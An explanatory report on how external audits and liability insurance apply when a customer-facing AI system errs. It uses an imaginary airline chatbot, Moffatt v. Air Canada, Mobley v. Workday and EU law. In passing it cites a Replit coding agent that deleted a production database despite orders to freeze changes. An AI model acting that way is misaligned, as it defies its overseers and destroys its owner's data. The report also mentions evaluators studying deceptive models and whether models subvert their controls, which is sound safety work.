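# Third-party audits and AI liability insurance: what they can and cannot do after an AI error

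## What an external audit and a liability policy do

Companies with customer-facing AI systems often pay for external audits and liability insurance to protect themselves. In an external audit, a party independent of the company examines an AI system, or how the company manages it, against stated criteria. Under a liability insurance contract, an insurer pays for the company's legal defence and for the damages it owes to people its AI system has harmed. Both practices are old, but auditors and insurers have only recently begun to adapt them to AI.

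### The chain behind a chatbot's answer

A customer who asks a question on an airline's website sees one assistant, but several companies are usually behind it. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose AI model. A vendor builds a product on that model, for example a customer-service assistant with its own written instructions and a search function, and licenses it to other businesses. The airline, as the deployer, connects the product to its refund rules and booking records and makes it available to the public.

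The deployer is the company closest to the customer, but it has the least control over the technology. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that a company that builds a model into its own service may have to answer for failures that began further up the supply chain. Their example is Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form.

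An imaginary airline's assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations in a 30-day month. After a model update, it gives wrong refund advice in 0.4% of them. Some customers read, for instance, that they can claim a reduced fare after flying, when the airline requires them to apply beforehand. Nobody notices for 45 days, during which the assistant handles 1,500,000 conversations and gives 6,000 customers wrong advice. They lose $600 each on average, $3.6 million in all. Because the other 99.6% of conversations go as they should, an employee who reads a few dozen transcripts will probably find nothing wrong.

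Something similar happened on a smaller scale when an Air Canada chatbot made up a refund policy and the airline had to honour the discount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in its list of AI failures.

Two changes make the matter more urgent in 2026. First, AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. The agents that Trout and colleagues describe place orders, move funds and modify software with little or no human oversight, so a faulty assistant could pay out or refuse refunds as well as misdescribe them. Second, insurers are starting to exclude AI losses. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts that ordinary business policies used to cover these losses because no clause excluded them. Since January 2026, however, US insurers have had optional standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability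 policies. By August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) had reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An audit is usually defined as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far stated criteria are fulfilled. This definition comes from the international standards for management systems, and ERA, the European Union's railway agency, reproduces it in its guidance. The criteria matter as much as the independence. An auditor can't check "The assistant should be reliable", but can check "Refund advice must match the published rules in at least 99.9% of test questions", a criterion the airline's assistant would fail after the update.

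Under a note to the same definition, an audit that an outside firm, such as a consultancy, conducts on a company's behalf still counts as internal. An external auditor has to be independent of the company it examines, although the company usually still pays for the audit.

Internal and external audits both have advantages. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), companies use their own audit teams to improve a product and to check that it complies with outside rules, but outsiders don't regard the results as credible. An internal auditor may have a conflict of interest, while a third party may not get to see critical data, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). The airline's own staff know the refund rules and can search every transcript, while an outside auditor may have only a test account and a folder of documents.

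The word "audit" also covers different kinds of work. Some auditors examine process, meaning the company's governance and quality management, and others examine the technology itself. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" mainly for the technology and use "assurance" for the combination, but many people in the field don't, so a company that orders an "audit" could receive either. At the airline, an auditor of process would check for a written rule that staff retest the assistant after every model update. A review of documents can confirm that the rule exists but easily miss that nobody followed it on the day of the update, or that the retest contained no refund questions.

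A performance evaluation measures how often the system gets its task right. Trout and colleagues compare it to measuring a car's stopping distance, as opposed to confirming that the car has brakes. For the airline, an evaluator would ask the assistant several thousand realistic refund questions and count the wrong answers. The result is an error rate for one version of the assistant on one set of questions. An evaluation can form part of an external audit, or the airline can run it alone.

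Certification produces a formal statement that a standard was met at a given time and within a given scope. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of the standards but issues no certificates. Separate certification bodies issue them, and accreditation bodies confirm that the certifiers are competent, although accreditation is not compulsory. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the British science and technology ministry, defines certification with reference to standards of "quality or performance", so a certificate need not cover both. A company can hold a valid certificate for the way it manages AI even if no certifier has ever measured how often its chatbot is wrong.

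Whatever form an examination takes, what it can reveal depends largely on which part of the chain it covers. Davis and colleagues explain that a traditional aerospace audit has to meet three conditions: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they test at the level where the fault would occur, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. AI practice falls far short of the third condition. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Of the 58 publications on whole-system audits that they reviewed, nearly two-thirds propose a method without applying one. (Their search ended in November 2024, so later practice may be somewhat better.) This gap is serious for the airline. The updated model may score higher than the old one on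 the provider's general tests, but only a test of the complete assistant would reveal whether it misstates refund rules when it works with the vendor's instructions and the airline's own documents.

Financial auditing has long had what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls an expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees, for example, that there is no fraud, while the auditor's task is narrower. The paper is about companies that develop the most capable models, but an airline's customers could similarly overestimate what an audit badge on a chat window guarantees.

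### How a liability policy works

The company pays a premium, usually yearly, and the insurer covers part of what the company may owe. Several terms in the contract determine how much the insurer covers.

The retention is the part of each claim that the company pays before the insurer pays anything. It is often a deductible. With a self-insured retention, the company typically also manages the claim, including the lawyers, until it has spent the agreed amount. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, usually for all claims in a policy year combined, and a sub-limit is a lower limit within it for one kind of loss. An exclusion is a kind of loss that the policy does not cover at all.

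In an error like the airline's, each $600 loss is smaller than almost any commercial retention, so the insurer's payment depends largely on whether the aggregation clause treats 6,000 such losses as one claim or as 6,000 separate claims.

A company that is sued may have to pay for lawyers as well as damages. Many liability policies contain a duty to defend, which means the insurer must provide and pay for the defence if someone sues the company over something the policy might cover, even if the suit turns out to be groundless. Other policies only reimburse the company for lawyers it has hired. In some policies, legal fees also count towards the policy's limit, which leaves less money for the people with claims. If the airline's customers bring a class action, the defence could be one of the most valuable parts of its policy.

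Liability cover pays for other people's losses. The company needs first-party cover for its own, either in a separate policy or as part of the same one. The $3.6 million that customers lost falls under liability cover once they claim it from the airline. The airline's own losses include overtime for staff who reread transcripts and the bookings it loses afterwards. In another case from Trout and colleagues' list, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes. The database's owner has suffered a loss even if nobody ever sues. Dedicated AI policies can include both kinds of cover, and ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* lists a chatbot that gives bad advice among the things they can cover.

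Finally, the type of policy determines which year's policy applies. Under an occurrence policy, it is the one in force when the harm happened. Professional liability policies, where a company would usually look for cover against bad advice, are mostly claims-made. This means the policy in force when the claim arrives applies, even if the mistake is older, provided the mistake does not predate a cut-off date in the contract. Suppose the faulty update goes live on 1 December and the airline's claims-made policy renews on 1 January. About 4,100 of the 6,000 customers get their wrong advice in December. If they all claim in late January, the new policy applies to all their claims, and the airline cannot fall back on the old wording if the insurer added an AI exclusion at renewal.

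### The timeline of an error

An external audit helps mostly before a faulty version goes live, and a liability policy helps mostly after the company has compensated customers. In between, while customers are losing money, the company largely has to find the error and respond to it on its own.

Before the update, an auditor can find that nobody retests the assistant when the model changes, and the airline can fix that. An audit can come before the update even if the assistant is already in use. Kim and colleagues describe audits as happening mainly after deployment, and DSIT marks every technique in its guide as usable in live operation. An auditor who examines the running assistant in October and finds it in good order has examined it before the December fault existed. The insurer also has some influence at this stage, because underwriters, who decide whether to insure and at what price,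 ask about controls before they offer terms. They usually use a questionnaire, which Trout and colleagues criticise as an annual snapshot.

On an average day during the 45 days, 133 more customers get wrong advice and together lose $80,000. If the airline's audit falls on one fixed day a year, and the update could come at any time, the chance that the audit lands inside the 45 days is about one in eight. Quarterly tests raise the chance to about one in two, but they would still have to include the right refund questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for continuing assessment because organisations and systems both change, and findings from a single date become outdated. Trout and colleagues want frequent evaluations, for instance quarterly. Their lead author's employer maintains a certification standard with quarterly tests, so they have an interest in recommending such tests, though the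 arithmetic supports testing more than once a year. They also propose that model providers pass usage data to insurers, which might one day let an insurer detect problems early. For now, a liability insurer generally learns of an error when its policyholder reports it.

The airline has the evidence all along, in its transcripts, complaints and the refund requests its staff turn down. If someone connects these records on day 5, about 670 customers have lost some $400,000, and by day 45 the loss is nine times as large.

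When the airline discovers the error, its urgent job is to switch the assistant off or return it to the earlier version. An audit report can help by recording which version the auditor tested and how it behaved. The insurer may be able to offer more help. Cyber insurers already run 24-hour hotlines and keep lawyers and forensic firms on call. Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to do the same, but they say the specialist skill of containing a misbehaving AI system is only beginning to develop. The airline should therefore assume that its own engineers and the vendor's will have to do this technical work.

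The policy is most useful once the airline has to compensate people. The insurer's claims adjuster establishes what went wrong and whether the policy covers it. If it does, the insurer pays the part of the loss above the retention and within the limit. The adjuster needs logs of what customers asked and what the assistant answered to do this. If the airline didn't keep them, it will struggle to prove its loss to the insurer, and it may not know which 6,000 customers to pay.

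## Who must answer for the error

Liability insurance covers only what a company legally owes to others. So before a deployer looks for a policy, it should work out who could claim against it after an error, and whom it could claim against in turn. For this it needs its terms with customers, its contract with the vendor and, if the vendor will share them, the vendor's terms with the model provider. It can then pick one plausible error and trace the loss from its customers to the model provider. The imaginary airline would start with 6,000 customers who are each about $600 short. The nearest precedent concerns one customer in the same position.

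### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee had mentioned applying after travel.

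Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two one-way tickets for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes, and won in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

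Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. It did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Nobody could have recovered money from the chatbot anyway. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that AI systems are property under current law, with no duties of their own and no capacity to be sued. They compare this to harm caused by an animal, where the victim sues the owner or keeper.

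To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers found all five. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of a website was accurate or have to check one part against another.

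The airline also invoked its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not produce the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. It produced no evidence of the true bereavement fare either, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (Two slips of addition in the decision cost Moffatt $20. On the tribunal's own figures for fares and taxes, the damages come to $670.88.)

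The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. That gives deployers good reason to take it seriously, because Rivers needed no new law to reach the result and a judge elsewhere might not either.

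Interest and fees added about a quarter to Moffatt's damages. At the same rate, 6,000 successful claims would cost the imaginary airline about $4.5 million instead of $3.6 million. The airline would probably lose fewer claims than that, because many people don't pursue $600, and some of those who do could not prove reliance. For example, a customer who had read the correct rule in a booking confirmation would have a weak case.

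### Whether the vendor shares the liability

Moffatt filed a claim only against the airline, and the decision does not mention who built the chatbot. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether people can sue the vendor of an AI product that another company used on them.

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. American discrimination statutes apply to an employer's "agent" as well as to the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent because employers had handed part of their hiring to it.

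In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let that argument proceed. The law firm Seyfarth notes that she dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an "employment agency". The claims of intentional discrimination also failed at this stage. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

Judge Lin distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that is only a tool. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. But according to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Chang proposes drawing the line by how much weight the software's output carries. Under that test, the vendor is still an agent if recruiters may overrule a recommendation but almost never do. Workday contests the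 whole theory, but California wrote something close to it into its employment regulations in October 2025.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, and more than 15,000 people have opted in. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the amended claims (Fellows 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). Claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

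On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to dissolve the collective and refuse permission for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer chose and configured the features, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the people who joined. It has also argued that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim at all. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held the same. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

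If Workday loses, claimants will be able to sue it as well as the employer. Fellows expects claimants to keep suing employers because employers make most of the decisions. The case matters directly to the airline if it uses AI to screen job applicants, but much less for refund advice, since it depends on the word "agent" in discrimination statutes. A customer who wanted to sue the assistant's vendor for negligence would first have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care to someone it had never dealt with, so most customers would find it easier to sue the airline.

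### What a certificate proves in court

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable company would. Negligent misrepresentation applies the same idea to wrong statements. In both, the claimant has to show carelessness, and the company can respond with evidence that it was careful, such as an audit report or a certificate. Such evidence might have helped Air Canada, which gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

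Such evidence is rarely a complete defence, because it may cover only the company's management of AI or an earlier version of the assistant. A certificate may also help the claimant. If the airline was certified partly because it required staff to retest the assistant after every update, and staff then skipped the retest, the claimant can cite that requirement as the measure of reasonable care.

In a misrepresentation case, a certificate is relevant mainly to the third of the five elements, negligence. It doesn't make the advice less wrong or reduce the loss. A badge reading "independently audited" on the chat window could also help a customer prove the fourth element, reliance, because it gives customers another reason to trust the answers.

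Product liability works differently because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court will consider the relevant safety rules, so proof that the product met them helps the manufacturer. But compliance is a defence by itself only if the law required the feature that caused the harm.

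If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply with an order to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an audit report with unfavorable findings.

American law is less clear about software. Mukherjee and Chang quote an influential restatement of product liability law that refers to "tangible personal property", a phrase that does not obviously cover a chatbot.

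### Proposals for a legal presumption of care

Some reformers want certificates to count for more in court. They propose that governments license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to test AI systems against approved criteria. If a certified company caused harm, the court would presume it had taken reasonable care. The claimant could usually rebut this presumption with evidence, but in a stronger version the certificate would be a full defence. Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, is one attempt to give certified AI developers this kind of protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage.

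The main argument for licensing is that it would give companies a reason to submit to demanding tests. A company that pays for one today cannot know how a court will treat the result. Licensing would also let the state set a minimum quality for verifiers, whereas accreditation is now voluntary. Judges would get a specialist's finding on a technical question, and insurers would find liability easier to predict. Trout and colleagues similarly want governments to recognise effective private standards and reduce legal uncertainty, and they want accreditation programmes for auditors.

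The main argument against the presumption is that victims would bear the cost of rebutting it. A customer with $600 at stake could need the airline's logs and an expert whose fee exceeds the claim. Verifiers would also have a motive to be lenient, because they would compete for the business of the companies they test. And a certified company would have less legal incentive to exceed the certification criteria.

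Legislators could suspend the presumption after each model change until a verifier has tested the new version, and could limit it to the functions the verifier tested. It would then not protect the airline after an untested update. But if a yearly certificate covered every later version, customers could be left with much of the $3.6 million loss. The European directive also uses presumptions to deal with technical complexity, but its presumptions help the claimant.

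### What the vendor has agreed to pay

Once the airline has paid its customers, it will want the money back from the vendor, and the contract between the two companies largely determines whether it gets any. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other side for stated losses, often including legal costs. A liability cap limits the total the vendor will pay. In a disclaimer, the vendor declines to promise something, such as the accuracy of the assistant's answers.

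Chang thinks contracts should divide the risk, and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers. But this works well only if both sides have bargaining power. Many deployers have little, and vendors may not have much more when they deal with model providers, three of which account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Large companies can also write terms in their own favour. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

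Suppose the airline's vendor charges $20,000 a month and caps its liability at twelve months' fees, a common type of cap. The airline pays out $3.6 million and recovers at most $240,000 from the vendor, or $40 of the $600 it paid each customer.

The airline may not recover even that. Some indemnities for AI products cover copyright claims but not wrong answers. An exclusion of "indirect" losses could rule out compensation for bookings the airline later loses. If the indemnity covers only claims by third parties, the vendor may refuse to pay for refunds the airline made before anyone made a claim. The airline can avoid that dispute by negotiating a clause on voluntary refunds before it signs.

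The vendor may also blame the airline, for example for uploading an outdated fare rule. Fellows advises employers to check a vendor's representations about bias testing, its indemnities and their own audit rights, and similar checks make sense for a customer-service assistant. The airline should also ask for advance notice of model updates, time to test them, and access to logs that show which version gave which answer. Without these logs, the airline will struggle to prove that the vendor's product was at fault. A small vendor may not be able to pay what it owes under an indemnity, so the airline should also ask whether the vendor has its own insurance.

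The airline usually has no contract with the model provider. If the provider's update caused the error, the vendor may have a claim against the provider, but a separate liability cap probably limits that claim.

A disclaimer to customers is no substitute for recovering losses from the vendor. The airline could print "The assistant can make mistakes, please check our fare rules" under the chat window. *Moffatt* does not settle whether a clear contract term would have worked, because Air Canada never produced one. But Rivers refused to expect customers to check one part of the website against another, which they would have to do to follow this notice. Consumer law in many countries also limits how far a business can exclude its liability.

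### The position in the European Union

According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the EU's new product liability rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products. An AI system already in use before that date can still come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, for instance by creating a new hazard that the manufacturer had not foreseen.

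The directive expressly covers software, even if customers only use it over the internet. A company that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer, so an airline that presents a vendor's assistant as its own may be liable as if it had built the assistant. If a manufacturer controlled a later update, it cannot escape liability by showing that the update introduced the fault.

Even so, the directive would not help the airline's 6,000 customers. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover discrimination or pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any of these harms. Information does not count as a product, so wrong advice might fall outside the directive even if it led to an injury, though courts have yet to settle how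 that applies to a chatbot's answers. The customers would have to rely on national contract, negligence and consumer protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

It would be different if a fault in the airline's app wiped the holiday photos from a customer's phone. If both the airline and the vendor were liable, the customer could claim the full amount from either, and the one that paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law. However, a company that builds a small software maker's component into its product cannot recover from that maker if it has waived its right of recourse by contract.

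The EU has no separate liability law for AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded the proposal's return in October 2026, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

The AI Act, however, mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, and does little to compensate victims. Its heaviest duties for deployers concern high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee them, monitor how they work and keep their logs for at least six months. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses like hiring, and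 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An assistant that only gives refund advice would not normally be high-risk. But since 2 August 2026, the provider of a chatbot has had to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An airline that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name can be the provider.

### The airline's position

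The table shows what the airline can establish before it buys anything. It does not cover claims against individual directors and managers, or which insurance policy applies.

| Claimant | Legal basis | Who pays first | Who may reimburse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with wrong refund advice | Negligent misrepresentation, contract or consumer law | Airline | Vendor, up to the cap, if the indemnity covers wrong answers |
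| EU customer whose private files a faulty app destroyed | Product liability | Airline, if it counts as a manufacturer, or vendor | The other liable companies, under national law and their contracts |
| Job applicant whom AI software screened out | Discrimination law | Airline as employer, possibly the vendor too | Whichever of the two gave an indemnity |
| Airline, for staff overtime and lost bookings | Breach of the vendor contract | Airline | Vendor, up to the cap, unless the contract excludes such losses |

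## Commissioning an external audit

An airline that will bear most of the cost of its assistant's errors has good reason to hire an outside auditor to look for them first. Whether the auditor finds any depends largely on what the airline asks for. Before requesting quotes, the airline should decide what the auditor will examine, by which criteria and with what access. Otherwise, it won't be able to compare the quotes.

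### What to audit

The auditor can examine the model, the deployed product, or the management system (the rules, roles and records a company uses to run its AI).

One audit of a model can serve every company that builds on it. But the airline can rarely commission one, because the model provider decides who gets access. The airline can read what the provider and its evaluators publish, but even a thorough report on the model won't cover the airline's fare rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an abstraction error to draw conclusions about the whole from an examination of one part.

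An audit of the deployed product covers the assistant together with the vendor's instructions and the airline's documents. Only this kind of audit can produce an error rate for the refund advice customers get, but it requires the vendor's cooperation and the result applies to only one configuration of the product.

An audit of the management system goes out of date more slowly, and it can cover all the company's AI, including any hiring software. The auditor might find, for example, that no employee is responsible for retesting the assistant after an update. But this kind of audit doesn't measure how often the assistant is wrong.

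Kim and colleagues recommend examining both process and results, because each gives useful but incomplete information. In their method, the assessor interviews everyone with a role in the system, from managers to the people it affects, inspects data and test results, and rates the findings against a list of good practices. They tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They did not try to show that good processes cause good results.

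The airline should probably spend most of the budget on testing the deployed refund assistant and add a short review of how staff handle updates.

### Which criteria to use

Trout and colleagues compare four published sets of criteria that an auditor could use. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which owns one of the four, AIUC-1. They disclose the conflict and say they used only the published texts and noted AIUC-1's disadvantages too. Their co-authors from other organisations checked the comparison for fairness but take no position on AIUC-1's merits.

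| Criteria | Type | Requirement on invented answers | Pass mark | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International standard for management systems, with certification | None specific. The company must define and document how it checks its system | None | Every few years, probably five |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary framework from a US government institute | Names the risk and recommends safeguards, but requires nothing | None | Every few years |
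| STAR for AI (2025) | Standard from the Cloud Security Alliance, with certification | None specific. A general control on checking outputs covers them | None | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Private standard for AI agents, with certification | Prescribes safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source documents, and outside tests | Yes, in quarterly performance tests | Quarterly |

ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible enough to suit almost any company, but an airline could meet its requirement with a test plan that contained no refund questions. The NIST framework offers no certificate, but an airline that expects American lawsuits has a reason to follow it, because Trout and colleagues think US courts will refer to it more often than to the ISO standard. They base this on cybersecurity cases, where courts prefer NIST's free public framework. STAR for AI contains detailed technical guidance,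 mostly on security, so it might suit a vendor that stores booking records.

AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing the airline's problem. One of its mandatory controls, *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires companies to appoint outside experts to test for invented answers at least every three months, and to keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence. This description is based on myctrl.tools' copy from April 2026, and the wording may have changed since. AIUC-1 certification applies to a specific AI system or product, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*, an entry for a sales-coaching product. BSI, the British standards and certification company, audits the policies and operational controls. The scheme also includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail.

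The detail in AIUC-1 has drawbacks. Trout and colleagues describe the standard as rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target", and it has no controls for the model provider. Its pass mark may also be of limited use to the airline, because a general test for invented answers might include few questions about refunds. An assistant could pass while getting one particular fare rule wrong every time. If the vendor already has a certificate, the airline should ask which version, instructions and documents the testers used, because its own may all be different.

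Whichever standard it chooses, the airline should therefore add its own criterion, such as 99.9% accuracy on refund questions. It also has to define a wrong answer, and the definition should cover any answer that misstates the rule but links to the correct version, like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave.

### How many conversations to test

Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 conversations and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 conversations are correct is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the auditor can report a 95% upper bound of 0.1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. The airline has 1,000,000 conversations a month, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrong answers a month, which could still do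 a lot of harm. To lower the bound to 100 wrong answers a month, the auditor would have to test 30,000 conversations and find no errors.

Smaller samples can miss a serious fault altogether. At the airline's error rate of 0.4%, the chance that a sample of 500 conversations contains no wrong refund advice is 0.996^500, or about 13%. The auditor needs about 750 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. In a sample of 3,000, the auditor would expect to see 12 errors and would almost certainly see at least one.

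Conversely, a good assistant may fail if the pass mark is strict. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, an auditor with 3,000 conversations can't allow any errors, because even one raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would pass that test only 22% of the time. With 10,000 conversations, the auditor could allow four errors, and the same assistant would pass 44% of the time. The airline should agree with the vendor on the sample size and the permitted number of errors before testing starts, or they may end up arguing about whether one error was bad luck.

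These calculations assume that the sample is random, that it represents what customers ask, and that the reviewer recognises every error. The sample isn't random if the vendor picks the transcripts, and it isn't representative if testers write only clear, polite questions in English. A reviewer who doesn't know the fare rules will accept confident wrong answers. If the reviewer catches only four errors in five, finding none in 3,000 conversations puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.125%, or 1,250 wrong answers a month.

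The auditor can learn much more from a sample by drawing it only from conversations on the riskiest subject. Suppose 5% of the airline's conversations are about refunds. The 4,000 wrong answers in a 30-day month then all fall within 50,000 conversations, an error rate of 8%. A random sample of just 36 refund conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. A random sample of 3,000 from all conversations would include only about 150 on refunds. But the auditor learns nothing about baggage or visas from a refund sample, so the airline has to decide in advance which wrong answers would cost customers the most.

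### What access the auditor needs

To draw a random sample, the auditor needs the complete log of conversations, or at least supervised access to it. An auditor with only a test account can ask questions, but has to trust the airline's claim that the account runs the same version as the public website.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor took on trust. The paper applies them to companies that develop the most capable models.

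- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper called this the peak of current practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a baseline.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
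- At AAL-3, the auditor would accept fewer assumptions and assess the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- At AAL-4, the auditor could also rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so no audit a company can buy today rules out serious deception. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from demand for deeper audits. Still, a deployer can apply the paper's basic idea by requiring the auditor to list every fact they accepted without checking.

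In late 2026, two model providers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded" evaluators examine dangers such as deceptive models, not refund advice, but their agreements are useful examples of access terms.

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

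OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and to selected internal tests and records. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

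Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might therefore be unable to reach a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

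An airline can put similar terms in its own audit contract. The auditor should get the full conversation log with customers' names removed, the history of versions and instructions, the fare rules in force on each date, and interviews with the staff who approve updates. The vendor may hold some of this, so the airline needs the vendor's agreement before the audit begins. The audit should also follow Transluce's practice of publishing refusals, so that readers of the report know if the vendor won't show the auditor its instructions.

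### Who should do the audit, and who should pay

The auditor needs to understand both AI testing and the subject the assistant advises on. A firm that certifies management systems may have little experience of testing chatbots, and a technical lab may not know when a bereavement fare is refundable. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting or a consortium when no single organisation has all the skills. The airline could hire a testing firm and have a fares specialist from outside the assistant's team mark the answers. The specialist should not know which version of the assistant produced each answer.

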